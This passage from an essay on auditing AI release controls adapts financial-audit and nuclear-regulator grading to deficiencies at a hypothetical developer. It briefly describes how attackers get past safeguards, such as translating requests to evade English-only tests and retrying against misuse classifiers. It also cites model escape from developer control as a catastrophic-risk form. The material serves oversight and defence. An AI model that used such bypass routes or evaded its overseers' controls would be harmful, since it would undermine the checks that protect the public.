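Both standards measure a deficiency against an objective, and the same approach works for release controls. Tarnbrook's late signatures are pervasive but not severe. The override is both pervasive and severe, because any product lead could have used it on any release. The English-only test may be severe but not pervasive if the red team covered every language in its other tests.

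The standards set no fixed threshold for "severe". Audit firms can manage without one because they share detailed rules on what a sound audit involves and a regulator inspects their work. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so one company may grade a failure as severe while another treats it as a routine exception. A scale for release controls needs a threshold that every company's auditors can use.

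### A ladder of magnitudes

The Illinois Act supplies one such line. The Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
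- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. The rest of it concerns consequences, whereas the developers' frameworks describe what a model can do. An auditor can test a model's abilities before release but has to guess at the consequences, so she needs both the definition and the frameworks. She can use the frameworks' capability levels to classify a model and the Illinois figures to justify treating some levels as the equivalent of "material".

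OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is far above the Illinois threshold. A model that could contribute to an incident killing 60 people might therefore stay below OpenAI's thresholds and still pose a catastrophic risk under the Act. This is a good reason not to rely on a company's thresholds alone.

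METR quotes similar levels from other companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Anthropic's CBRN-3 covers a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. CBRN-4 covers one that can substantially help a moderately resourced state program. Google DeepMind's "CBRN uplift level 1" covers a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". Microsoft also describes lower levels, including one for a model that gives some help to an expert working on a known threat.

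Companies revise these documents. Anthropic's levels come from a version it has since replaced, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would develop its framework further. An auditor can still use an old description of an ability to measure danger, because she isn't enforcing the policy it came from.

The ladder below combines these markers. Its rungs and their grades were created for the adapted scale, and no company or regulator has adopted them.

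| Rung | What the model could do | Existing markers | Highest possible grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Add little to what people can find elsewhere | Microsoft's "Low"; the Illinois exclusion for public information | Lowest |
| 2. Serious | Give real help with harm below the Illinois line | Microsoft's "Medium", if the likely harm is below the line | Middle |
| 3. Catastrophic | Contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The Illinois figures; OpenAI's "High"; Anthropic's CBRN-3; Google DeepMind's CBRN uplift level 1 | Top |
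| 4. Unprecedented | Help create a new kind of threat, or attack well-protected systems without human guidance | OpenAI's "Critical"; Anthropic's CBRN-4 | Top, even if only staff use the model |

The rung sets only the highest grade a deficiency can receive. For example, a late signature on the release of a rung 3 model gets the lowest grade if it could not have allowed a dangerous release. The step from rung 2 to rung 3 is the equivalent of the wholesaler's $5 million materiality figure.

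The auditor should place a model on the ladder according to what it can do without its safeguards, just as she would start from the wholesaler's gross exposure of $40 million before considering how often the control fails. If she gave credit for the safeguards at this stage, she would be assuming that they work, which is part of what the release review is supposed to establish. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that testers need access to versions without guardrails to find the upper limit of a system's risk.

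Release 9 shows why the ladder uses several markers. The model was above Tarnbrook's threshold for help with cyberattacks, but the Illinois definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step could do $2 billion in damage and still fall outside that definition. The damage is what matters for grading, so the ladder keeps the Act's figures and drops its list of incidents. If help from the model could plausibly lead to damage on that scale, release 9 is on rung 3 and the top grade is possible. Whether it deserves that grade depends on likelihood, which here means how easily an attacker could have exploited the weaker language.

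The ladder will become less useful as models improve. If all of a developer's models are on rung 3 or above, the rungs no longer distinguish one release from another, and the grade will depend almost entirely on likelihood. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses part of this problem. According to METR, it calls for developers to define, for each major risk, at least one measurable tier that the model has not yet reached. A ladder for release controls should include rungs that no model has reached yet for the same reason.

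### When nobody has tested the model

Placing a model on the ladder requires testing it, but the failures that matter most are often skipped or unfinished tests. For this reason, Tarnbrook did not know which rung release 17 belonged on when it put it out.

The cautious rule is to assume the worst capability that the company has not ruled out. Without this rule, a company would do better to skip a test than to run it and get a bad result. Financial auditors face a similar problem when a client withholds records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors follow the established practice and draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without adequate justification. A company that skips an evaluation may have nothing to hand over, so it isn't refusing access, but it would benefit from the missing evidence in the same way.

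OpenAI applied a version of the rule to its own model Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability in cyberattacks. Without waiting for a firm answer, it imposed its strictest security safeguards on all work with Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools, as described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many of its research jobs were still on hold on 18 August because they did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had led the company to place the model at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

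In that case the cautious assumption turned out to be correct. But OpenAI already had test results and expert opinions that suggested the higher level, and an auditor assessing a skipped evaluation may have neither.

A missing test can't rule anything out, so under this rule every skipped review would seem to put the model on rung 4 and make the top grade possible. Suppose a Tarnbrook team corrects the spelling in a customer-service model's standing instructions and releases the model without a new evaluation. If the auditors report that in the same terms as the override, the board will learn to ignore the top grade. Staff will also have a strong reason to argue that minor changes are not releases, which would remove those changes from the register.

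A skipped test is rarely the only evidence. Most releases are new versions of older models, and the company may have evaluated the previous version thoroughly. The auditor can start from those results and ask how much the new version could differ from the old one. The higher capability counts as "ruled out" if the available evidence makes it no more than a remote possibility, which is the same cut-off as in the financial scale.

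Some invented scores show how this works. Suppose Tarnbrook's test for help with biological weapons has a threshold of 60 points, and the last eight updates of ordinary size each raised a model's score by between 1 and 6 points. The predecessor of release 17 scored 58. Another rise of 6 would take the new version to 64:

58 + 6 = 64, which is above 60.

Rung 3 is therefore still possible, and the override can receive the top grade. The customer-service model's predecessor scored 20. Even a rise of 6 would bring the score only to 26, well below the threshold. If the results for other dangers are similar, skipping the evaluation gets the lowest grade.

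If the next update resembles the previous eight, there is a one-in-nine chance, or about 11 percent, that it will raise the score by more than any of them did, so the largest rise so far is not a safe upper limit. A model that scored 53 would be uncomfortably close to the threshold, although a rise of 6 would leave it just below. The customer-service model has a margin of 40 points, more than six times the largest rise, so judging it doesn't require such a precise calculation.

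The comparison also fails if the new version differs from the old one in kind. Schuett warns that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, so a steady series of scores is weak evidence about a model trained in a new way or with far more computing power. Brundage and colleagues explain that giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter can also substantially change how people might misuse it, even if the model itself stays the same. If Tarnbrook let the customer-service model run code, the old cyberattack results would no longer hold, though the old biology results probably would. The auditor would have to assess each kind of danger separately and use the highest rung she could not rule out.

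Developers could make this easier by deciding in advance which changes are large enough to need a full evaluation. From 2028, the Illinois Act will require large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they determine that a model is "substantially modified" and needs a new transparency report. An auditor could start with those criteria, but a company that sets the threshold too high would avoid both the report and the grade. The auditor should therefore check the criteria against the test scores from past updates.

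The auditor should also accept only evidence that the company had on the day of the release. Otherwise staff could release without the evaluation, run it afterwards and ask for a lower grade if the result was good. Release 17 therefore stays on rung 3, whatever its later score. If the reviewer and the executive had been able to show that the interim results already covered the most dangerous tasks, the auditor could have taken that into account.

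If a developer skips the evaluation of a wholly new model, no earlier model is similar enough to help the auditor judge the possible harm, so the auditor usually cannot rule out the most severe grade. This seems right, because the company knows least about such a release.

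## Likelihood when the harm is rare and severe

Within the limit set by a model's rung on the ladder, a deficiency's grade depends on how likely a dangerous release is. The financial scale uses the same likelihood cut-off, anything more than remote, for a $5 million misstatement as for a $5 billion one. This cut-off can be too lax for release controls, because a chance that an accountant would sensibly call slight may be far too high if the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

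### A small chance taken twenty times a year

Suppose a developer makes *N* releases a year, and each has a chance *q* of being dangerous. A deficient control misses a dangerous release with probability *f*, and the remaining safeguards miss it, or catch it too late, with probability *m*. The chance that any one release is dangerous and gets past everything is *q* × *f* × *m*. The chance *P* that this happens at least once in a year is

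*P* = 1 − (1 − *q* × *f* × *m*)ᴺ.

The part in parentheses is the chance that a single release does not fail in this way. Raising it to the power of *N* gives the chance of a year without such a failure.

At Tarnbrook, *N* is 20. One of those releases, release 9, was probably dangerous, so 0.05 is a natural first guess for *q*. The other two values are pure invention. Assume that the unrestricted override lets 30 percent of dangerous releases past the evaluation step (*f* = 0.3), and that everything else at the company would miss a fifth of those (*m* = 0.2). Then

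*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.003)²⁰ ≈ 5.8 percent.

If the other safeguards are worthless, *m* is 1 and *P* rises to about 26 percent.

Many accountants would put these two results on opposite sides of the line between "remote" and "reasonably possible". Harrison and Tomassini (1989), in *Judging the probability of a contingent loss*, asked 45 experienced auditors from the largest US firms what numbers they attached to the likelihood terms in FAS 5. On average, the auditors put that line at 16 percent, and the line between "reasonably possible" and "probable" at 68 percent. The survey is old and dealt with losses rather than controls, but an auditor who used the 16 percent average would call 5.8 percent remote and would not give the override the top grade.

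A chance of 5.8 percent a year comes to about 45 percent over ten years. Ten companies like Tarnbrook would together run the same risk in a single year. Few people outside the industry would call that slight if the release in question could contribute to more than 50 deaths. Even within financial reporting, Aharony and Dotan (2004), in *A Comparative Analysis of Auditor, Manager and Financial Analyst Interpretations*, found that financial analysts, who rely on the words "remote" and "probable", gave more conservative numbers for them than the managers and auditors who apply them.

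The formula simplifies by using the same risk for every release and treating the failures as unrelated. If one cause disables both the control and its backup, the true figure is higher.

### A threshold that falls as the harm grows

A stricter cut-off follows from the idea of expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Let *C* be the size of the harm and *T* the expected harm per year that the company may tolerate from one deficiency. The highest tolerable probability, *p\**, is then

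*p\** = *T* / *C*.

Suppose that a 10 percent annual chance of a $1 million harm is just tolerable. *T* is then $100,000 a year, and the threshold falls in step with the harm:

| Possible harm | Highest tolerable chance per year |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% |
| $10 million | 1% |
| $100 million | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 0.01% |

A harm 1,000 times worse therefore turns a threshold of 10 percent into one of 0.01 percent.

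The auditor can't compare Tarnbrook's 5.8 percent directly with the last row. *P* is the chance of a dangerous release, while the table concerns the harm itself, and many dangerous releases hurt nobody. If *h* is the chance that a dangerous release leads to the harm, the expected harm is *P* × *h* × *C*, so the threshold for *P* is *T* / (*h* × *C*). Suppose that one dangerous release in a hundred leads to a harm of $1 billion, the damage figure in the Illinois Act. The threshold for *P* is then

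$100,000 / (0.01 × $1 billion) = 1 percent.

Tarnbrook's override is almost six times over this line, although it is well under the auditors' average of 16 percent.

Estimating *h* for each deficiency would again require the forecasts about terrorists and police that made harm a poor basis for grading. Instead, the board should choose *T* and *h* once for each rung, before anyone knows which deficiencies the auditors will find. It would be better for a regulator to choose them, because outsiders bear most of the harm. With the values above, the line would be 1 percent for rung 3, and 0.01 percent for rung 4 if a rung 4 harm came to $100 billion. Whoever sets the lines also has to decide how to count deaths, which the dollar figures leave out.

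Dividing by *C* gives one $1 billion disaster the same weight as a thousand $1 million mishaps. Many people would consider the disaster worse. A company can pay for a mishap and change its procedures before the next one, but a disaster may bankrupt it and leave the victims without compensation. Anyone who agrees would need a threshold that falls faster than the formula's as *C* rises.

### Objections to the falling threshold

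Nobody has good base rates for dangerous releases. They are rare, developers don't count them in a common way, and Tarnbrook's *q* comes from a single case. At the 90 percent confidence used in the wholesaler's audit, one dangerous release in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18 percent. If *q* is 18 percent, *P* is about 20 percent. If *q* is only 1 percent, *P* is still 1.2 percent. The whole range is above the 1 percent line, so the auditor can grade the override without knowing *q* precisely.

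The range would be less helpful if the other safeguards missed only 2 percent of dangerous releases rather than 20. *P* would then be between 0.1 and 2 percent, so it could fall on either side of the line. The auditor would have to learn more about *q* or treat the grade as uncertain, and she would also want to check that the safeguards really miss so few.

A second complaint is that the numbers are made up and the decimal point makes them look scientific. This is true of the 5.8 percent, which an auditor should report as "a few percent". She can usually work in powers of ten, because the thresholds for rungs 3 and 4 are a factor of 100 apart. She also doesn't always need a number. A note in AS 2201 lets financial auditors judge a possibility without a percentage, and the same approach would let her record that a deficiency is clearly above a threshold.

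However, auditors don't always interpret probability words consistently. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995), in *Context‐Dependence of Auditors' Interpretations of the SFAS No. 5 Probability Expressions*, found in an experiment that audit managers put a higher number on "probable" for common kinds of event than for rare ones, although the FASB meant the term to apply uniformly. If "remote" shifts in the same way, some auditors may already be lowering the cut-off for rare disasters, without recording it and to different degrees. Du, Stevens and McEnroe (2011), in *Improving consistency in interpreting SFAS 5 probability phrases*, found that people's interpretations varied less when each term came with a number. A rough shared number may therefore be better than a word left to each auditor's interpretation.

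The most serious objection is that every fault will get the top grade, because hardly any developer could prove that its review lets through a dangerous rung 4 release less than once in 10,000 years. The board would then have an unranked list again.

The remedy is to grade a deficiency by how much it increases the risk. Suppose only the security team could use Tarnbrook's override, and the evaluation step would then miss 3 percent of dangerous releases instead of 30 percent. *P* would be 0.6 percent, so the deficiency adds about 5.2 percentage points. The late signatures add nothing, so they get the lowest grade even for a rung 4 model.

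This does not fully answer the objection. On rung 4, the residual risk is 0.6 percent, which is 60 times the line, even when the review works as designed. That is a reason to redesign the review or hold back the model, and the auditors should tell the board this separately from the grades.

### How the US nuclear regulator grades rare disasters

Since 2000, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, has graded safety faults by how much they increase risk. Its inspectors face the same difficulty as an auditor of release controls, because a faulty pump may matter a great deal even though the accident it should prevent has never happened at that plant. The current rules are in *Significance Determination Process* (2026), which took effect on 18 May 2026.

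An inspector first separates the fault in the company's work from its physical result. If a safety pump fails because the company had no proper maintenance procedure, the missing procedure is the "performance deficiency" and the broken pump is the "degraded condition". This distinction resembles the one between a deficiency and a lapse. The NRC grades only conditions caused by the company's poor performance. It treats a random failure of a well-maintained pump as part of the normal risk of running a reactor.

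If the fault is more than minor, the inspector answers a set of screening questions. *The Significance Determination Process for Findings At-Power* (NRC, 2020) lists the questions for faults at a running reactor. One is whether safety equipment was out of action for longer than the plant's license conditions allow. If none of the answers points to a larger problem, the fault is Green, the lowest color, and the evaluation normally ends there. Otherwise, specialists estimate how much the fault increased the risk of an accident.

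They measure the increase mainly in core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's fuel. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) explains that the new annual frequency is an average of the frequencies with and without the fault, weighted by how long each applied. The increase is therefore the difference between the two frequencies, multiplied by the fraction of the year the fault lasted.

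Take an invented reactor with a normal core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year. With one pump broken, the frequency is 14 in 100,000, and the pump stays broken for three months. The increase is

(14 − 2) / 100,000 × 0.25 = 3 in 100,000 per year.

The answer determines the color. For some faults the NRC also looks at the frequency of a large early release, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes soon after the accident:

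| Color | Safety significance | Increase in core damage frequency per year | Increase in large early release frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 1 in 10,000,000 |
| White | Low | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Yellow | Moderate | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 | More than 1 in 100,000 |

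The broken pump is Yellow. If the same fault had increased the frequency of a large early release by 3 in 100,000, it would be Red. The thresholds in the last column are ten times lower because a release threatens the public more directly than damage that stays inside the reactor building. The NRC's threshold therefore falls as the harm gets worse, although the NRC did not derive it from the formula *T* / *C*.

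### Points for the barriers that remain

A broken pump matters less if another one can do its job. The NRC's *Significance Determination of Reactor Inspection Findings for At-Power Situations* (2000) gave inspectors a way to count such backups without a computer. The inspector first used the likely frequency of the triggering event and the duration of the fault to look up a letter from A to H. She then added up points for the equipment that still worked, each representing a tenfold reduction in the chance of failure.

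If a plant loses its outside power supply once every 10 to 100 years, and a fault in its emergency equipment has lasted more than 30 days, the letter is B. The color then depends on what safety equipment still works. The NRC uses "train" to mean a set of pumps, valves and other parts that can perform a safety function by itself.

| Remaining protection | Points | Assumed chance that it fails | Color |
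|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Certain | Red |
| One train | 2 | 1 in 100 | Red |
| Several similar trains | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Yellow |
| Two trains of different types | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | White |
| One train plus a system of several similar trains | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | Green |

If the fault had lasted less than three days, one remaining train would have been enough to lower the color from Red to White. When nobody knew the start of a fault, the inspector assumed it had lasted half the time since the equipment last worked.

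A group of similar trains got three points regardless of its size, because the same defect could disable them all. Two trains of different types got four points. If a safety function needed both a pump and a person to start it, the inspector used only the score of the less reliable one.

The rules for crediting recovery by staff were even stricter. An inspector could give one point for staff restoring the failed equipment, but only if they had enough time, access to the equipment, training, the necessary tools, and written procedures rather than a plan to improvise.

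The NRC has since archived these tables. They became less accurate as plants changed their equipment, so the agency moved to software models of each plant that its staff update regularly. AI developers change their systems far more often, so a fixed table of points for AI safeguards would probably go out of date faster.

The NRC's models draw on recorded rates of equipment failures and accidents, and no AI developer has comparable records. But the NRC calls the models "thinking frameworks" whose main use is to expose the assumptions behind a result, and its staff need only a reasonable basis for an assumption, not proof. The color bands are also wide enough that some errors in an estimate don't change the color. Where the NRC has no model, as for the pools that hold spent fuel, it uses a separate procedure with qualitative criteria, such as whether enough independent layers of protection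 and enough safety margin remain. An auditor of release controls could use the same criteria when even an order-of-magnitude estimate of likelihood would be a guess.

The agency also tells its analysts not to exaggerate a risk merely because they are uncertain about it. This is compatible with starting by assuming the worst capability that a developer has not ruled out, if evidence can change that assumption. In the 2000 version, the inspector started with cautious assumptions and relaxed them when the company produced evidence. The developer should have to produce the test results because it has them.

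For faults that may be worse than Green, a panel of NRC managers reviews the evidence, and the company can respond before the decision becomes final. The agency aims to finish within 255 days. At the pace Gomez and colleagues found, a leading AI developer would make two more major releases in that time, so a release review needs a provisional grade within days.

### The precision test for compensating controls

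In the formula, *m* represents everything that might still catch a dangerous release after the deficient control has missed it. Its value strongly affects the grade, so the auditor needs rules on which safeguards count. For a compensating control to count in a financial audit, the PCAOB expects it to be precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material (AS 2201, paragraph .68).

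Suppose the wholesaler's finance director compares payments with the budget each month and investigates any difference above $300,000. Over a year, she could miss up to $3.6 million in false invoices (12 × $300,000). That is less than the $5 million materiality threshold, so the comparison may justify a lower grade for the missing approvals. If she investigated only differences above $1 million, she could miss up to $12 million, and the auditor should give the comparison no credit, however carefully she performs it.

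The audit firms' *A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies* adds that a compensating control counts only if somebody has tested and evaluated it. The auditor also may not count it twice, first to reduce the estimated exposure and then to justify a lower grade. The same rule suits release controls. The auditor places a model on the ladder without its safeguards, so she can count the safeguards once, in *m*.

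For a release review, the equivalent of a material misstatement is a dangerous release on rung 3 or 4. A quarterly safety report to Tarnbrook's board might reveal that product leads had used the override ten times, but it would be unlikely to reveal a single use, which may be enough for a dangerous release. The report is worth having, but it is too imprecise to compensate for the override.

A safeguard should receive credit only if it is precise enough, the developer has tested it against the danger in question, it works independently of the failed control, and it acts before the harm becomes irreversible. Developers rely on several safeguards that could meet these conditions, but each can fail to do so for a different reason.

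**Misuse classifiers** are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. If a classifier stops 99 percent of requests for help with a weapon, and each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The auditor should therefore ask how often determined attackers succeed, and which languages and subjects the testers tried.

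The independence condition is harder for classifiers to meet. If Tarnbrook switches on its biology classifier only for models that the evaluation places above the threshold, the false entry for release 17 would have left the classifier off. The override would then have disabled both the evaluation and the classifier meant to back it up.

In **usage monitoring**, software or staff look for signs of misuse after people have begun using the model. It can catch an attack that takes weeks, such as a long series of questions about growing a virus. It is much weaker against a single answer that the attacker can copy and keep. Reviewers who read a random 1 percent of conversations have a 99 percent chance of missing any given dangerous one. Even a system that flags every dangerous conversation deserves little credit if nobody reads the flags until after the weekend.

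**Staged access** means releasing the model to a small group first. Suppose Tarnbrook had given release 17 only to forty vetted customers for the first 30 days. The evaluation finished on day 19, so a bad result could have stopped the wider release. An auditor would give credit for the delay if someone had to read the finished evaluation before opening the next stage, but not if the next stage opened automatically or depended on the same entry that the product lead had falsified. An auditor who has already used the small audience to lower the magnitude should not use it again to lower the likelihood.

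**Rollback** is the ability to withdraw a model or return to an earlier version. It does nothing until someone notices a problem, so the auditor should score monitoring and rollback together, using the score of the weaker one, as the NRC did with a pump and its operator. The NRC's conditions for human rescue also fit well here. A rollback deserves credit if staff have the authority, written steps and time to carry it out, and have practiced it. Rollback can't retrieve published weights or undo what an attacker has already learned from the model.

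### How much credit a tested safeguard deserves

Nobody appears to have published failure rates for AI safeguards that an auditor could use the way an NRC inspector used "1 in 100" for a train. Test results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. If a developer changes the model, the classifier or the languages it offers, a classifier that passed earlier tests should therefore lose its credit until someone tests it again.

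With those limits, an auditor could use the NRC's points and award them based on the developer's test results. At 90 percent confidence, 22 independent attempts without a failure support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10, which earns one point. It takes 230 such attempts to support 1 in 100, which earns two points, and about 2,300 to support 1 in 1,000. These figures apply only if the test attempts resemble real attacks. Attackers learn from their failures, so 230 attempts copied from an old list are much weaker evidence than 230 by skilled people who can change their methods. A cautious auditor might never give a single safeguard more than two points.

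The points show how much protection Tarnbrook would have needed to keep the override out of the top grade. The table uses the earlier values of 20 releases, *q* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.3, with the invented lines of 1 percent and 0.01 percent. For simplicity, it attributes all of *P* to the deficiency.

| Points for other safeguards | Chance per year of a dangerous release getting through | Grade if the model is on rung 3 | Grade if the model is on rung 4 |
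|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | Top | Top |
| 1 | 3% | Top | Top |
| 2 | 0.3% | Middle or lowest | Top |
| 3 | 0.03% | Middle or lowest | Top |
| 4 | 0.003% | Middle or lowest | Middle or lowest |

The override earns no points on the known facts. The reviewer and the executive both went ahead on interim results, and nobody has shown that a tested classifier was running. Two points would have kept the override out of the top grade. Tarnbrook could have earned them, for example, with a biology classifier that ran on every model regardless of the model's evaluation result and had withstood 230 serious attempts to bypass it.

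By the same reasoning, the English-only safeguard test belongs in the top grade if release 9 was on rung 3. An attacker can translate a request into another language in seconds, so finding the weak spot took little skill. The red team found it within weeks, but a criminal could have obtained working attack code on the first day. Tarnbrook could argue for the middle grade if it had monitored use in all six languages, had tested that monitoring, and could show that staff would have cut off an attacker before the code was complete.

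## Combining minor lapses across releases

Tarnbrook's override and its English-only test can each reach the top grade alone. Most faults that auditors find are smaller, and a developer could have dozens without any rising above the lowest grade. An auditor who grades them one at a time may miss a dangerous gap they create together, so the scale needs rules for combining them.

### Which lapses belong together

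The PCAOB gives financial auditors such a rule in a note to paragraph .65 of AS 2201. Lesser deficiencies can add up to a material weakness, so auditors must judge them together if they affect the same significant account or disclosure, relevant assertion, or component of internal control. An assertion is a claim implicit in an account, for example that the debts listed in it exist or that the list is complete.

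In one example from an appendix to the PCAOB's earlier *Auditing Standard No. 2*, a company has poor separation of duties over access to its information systems, has recorded several transactions wrongly, and is late in reconciling the balances those errors affect. Each fault is a significant deficiency, but together they are a material weakness because all three affect the same accounts. In another example, sales staff give customers discounts without telling the accounting department. Each discount is insignificant, but the total is material and the practice has gone on for years. In a third, a bank has three significant deficiencies in its controls over loans. Together they are a material weakness, partly because the bank's lending has grown rapidly and the same faults now affect more money. For an AI developer, the equivalent of that growth would be an increase in its models' capabilities.

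The financial groupings translate fairly well to a release review, although two of the groups below have no exact counterpart in the PCAOB's note.

| Financial audit | Release review | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same account or disclosure | Same hazard | A shortened biology evaluation and an untested biology classifier |
| Same assertion | Same control objective | Six signatures that came after the release |
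| Same component of internal control | Same component | Several lapses that no manager noticed all year |
| No direct counterpart | Same release | A model that went out with a thin evaluation and a hurried review |
| "Interaction of the deficiencies", one of the PCAOB's risk factors | Same underlying cause | Lapses by one team, through one tool, or under one deadline |

Lapses in the same release should be grouped together because a dangerous model gets out only if every step fails to catch it. Three lapses in one release are therefore worse than the same three in different releases. A lapse can also belong to several groups. For example, Tarnbrook's English-only test belongs in the groups for the cyberattack hazard, the objective of testing safeguards, and whatever led the red team to stop early.

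Financial auditors don't have to search for lesser deficiencies, so they combine only those they happen to find, and the PCAOB forbids them to report that they noted none. Auditors of a release review should search for minor lapses deliberately, or the combined grade will depend on which ones they happen to find. Tarnbrook has 100 steps a year, so its auditors can check them all.

### Whether a whole part of the system works

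The "component" grouping comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of American accounting and finance associations. Its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, revised in 2013, is the usual benchmark for financial controls in the United States. The framework has five components: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Seventeen principles define what the components require.

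COSO requires each component and each relevant principle to be present, meaning that the company has designed and introduced it, and functioning, meaning that it works in practice. The five components must also operate together. A company that fails any of these requirements has what COSO calls a major deficiency and can't describe its system of control as effective. A strong component doesn't make up for a failed one, so in a release review, an excellent red team would not compensate for executives who ignore its results.

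Under this test, lapses that are harmless in themselves can still matter. If nobody at Tarnbrook compared the dates on the approval forms with the release dates until the year-end audit, the late signatures would be evidence that monitoring was not working. A dangerous lapse could have gone unnoticed for just as long. The auditors would still give the late signatures the lowest grade, and they would grade the missing monitoring separately.

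The principles are so broad, however, that an auditor could attach almost any lapse to one of them. An auditor who concludes that a principle has failed should have to describe the dangerous release that the failure could allow.

### Lapses in different releases add up

Suppose Tarnbrook's auditors find twelve unrelated lapses in twelve releases of rung 3 models, the models that could contribute to a catastrophe. They estimate that each lapse had a 1 percent chance of letting a dangerous release through. That is exactly at the invented line for rung 3, so no single lapse gets the top grade. But the chance that at least one of them let a dangerous release through is

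1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11 percent.

If the lapses were not independent, the chance of at least one dangerous release could be much lower, but it could never exceed 12 percent, the sum of the individual chances. If all twelve evaluations used the same faulty test, which either misses a dangerous ability or does not, the chance might be close to 1 percent. The company would then be less likely to have a failure but more likely to have several at once.

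Skipped evaluations can add up in another way. A single skipped evaluation of Tarnbrook's customer-service model got the lowest grade, because the model's biology score of 20 was far below the threshold of 60 and recent updates had added at most 6 points each. If the team skips the evaluation seven times in a row, the score could have reached

20 + 7 × 6 = 62.

Each of the seven lapses looks minor if the auditor compares a version with the previous one. She should instead compare it with the last version the company fully evaluated.

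### Weak layers multiply

The steps of a release review act as successive layers, each of which can stop a dangerous model. If three layers each miss 10 percent of dangerous releases, and their failures are independent, only 0.1 percent get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each layer instead misses half, 12.5 percent get past (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A fivefold increase in each layer's miss rate therefore increases the review's overall miss rate 125-fold.

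Suppose Tarnbrook repairs its override the following year but slips into three new habits. The evaluation team leaves out half of the difficult tasks, the red team cuts its testing from five days to two, and the independent reviewer reads a summary instead of the full file. Assume each habit raises the share of dangerous releases that the layer misses from 10 to 50 percent. The table uses the earlier guess that 5 percent of Tarnbrook's 20 releases are dangerous, and excludes other safeguards.

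| Layers with a bad habit | Dangerous releases that pass all three layers | Chance per year of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Two | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Three | 12.5% | 11.8% |

An auditor who examines one habit and assumes that the other layers are sound will get 0.5 percent, which is below the 1 percent line for rung 3. Any two habits together exceed that line, and all three far exceed it. The PCAOB's example of three deficiencies that affect the same accounts shows the same pattern. The compensating controls that would justify a low grade for each habit are the layers that the other habits have weakened.

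Multiplication is also why lapses in one release are grouped separately. Suppose each of the three lapses happened only once during the year. If they happened in three different releases, the combined chance of a dangerous release getting through across those three would be about 0.08 percent. If they all happened in the same release, the chance would be about 0.6 percent, eight times as high, although the auditor would count three lapses in both cases.

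### One cause behind several failures

The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, which they often don't. A tight deadline can make the evaluators and the reviewer hurry in the same week. Nuclear engineers have used a simple correction called the beta-factor model since the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that disables all the layers at once, and that the rest are independent.

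Take two layers that each fail with probability *p* = 0.1, and let β be 0.2. One fifth of each layer's 10 percent failure rate, or 2 percent, then comes from the shared cause. The other 8 percent comes from causes that affect only that layer. Both layers fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails for reasons of its own:

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)² = 0.02 + 0.08² ≈ 2.6 percent.

If the layers failed independently, the joint failure rate would be 1 percent. About three quarters of the joint failures come from the shared cause, so improving either layer alone would not help much. Adding a third layer of the same kind would reduce the rate only from 2.6 to about 2.1 percent, whereas if all the layers were independent, it would reduce the rate from 1 to 0.1 percent.

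The override in release 17 was a shared cause of this sort, because it left the reviewer and the executive relying on the same interim results. Tarnbrook's list shows it as a single lapse, although it meant that three layers were no longer independent checks.

Nobody appears to have measured β for release reviews. An auditor could start with a rough estimate from the developer's records by counting how often a lapse in one layer came with a lapse in another for the same reason. The estimate would be very uncertain with only a handful of lapses, but even a small β matters. At β = 0.05, the two layers would fail together about 1.4 percent of the time, 40 percent more often than if they failed independently. The model also treats a shared cause as disabling every layer completely. A deadline usually weakens people's work without stopping it, which is closer to the case of three bad habits.

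### What twenty releases can prove

All these calculations require failure rates, and a developer makes few releases from which to estimate them. Tarnbrook's auditors read every file, so they know last year's rate of lapses exactly. If they found two lapses in the same control over 20 releases, the rate was 10 percent. The wholesaler's auditor saw only a sample of the invoices and so needed an upper limit on the rate even to describe the past year.

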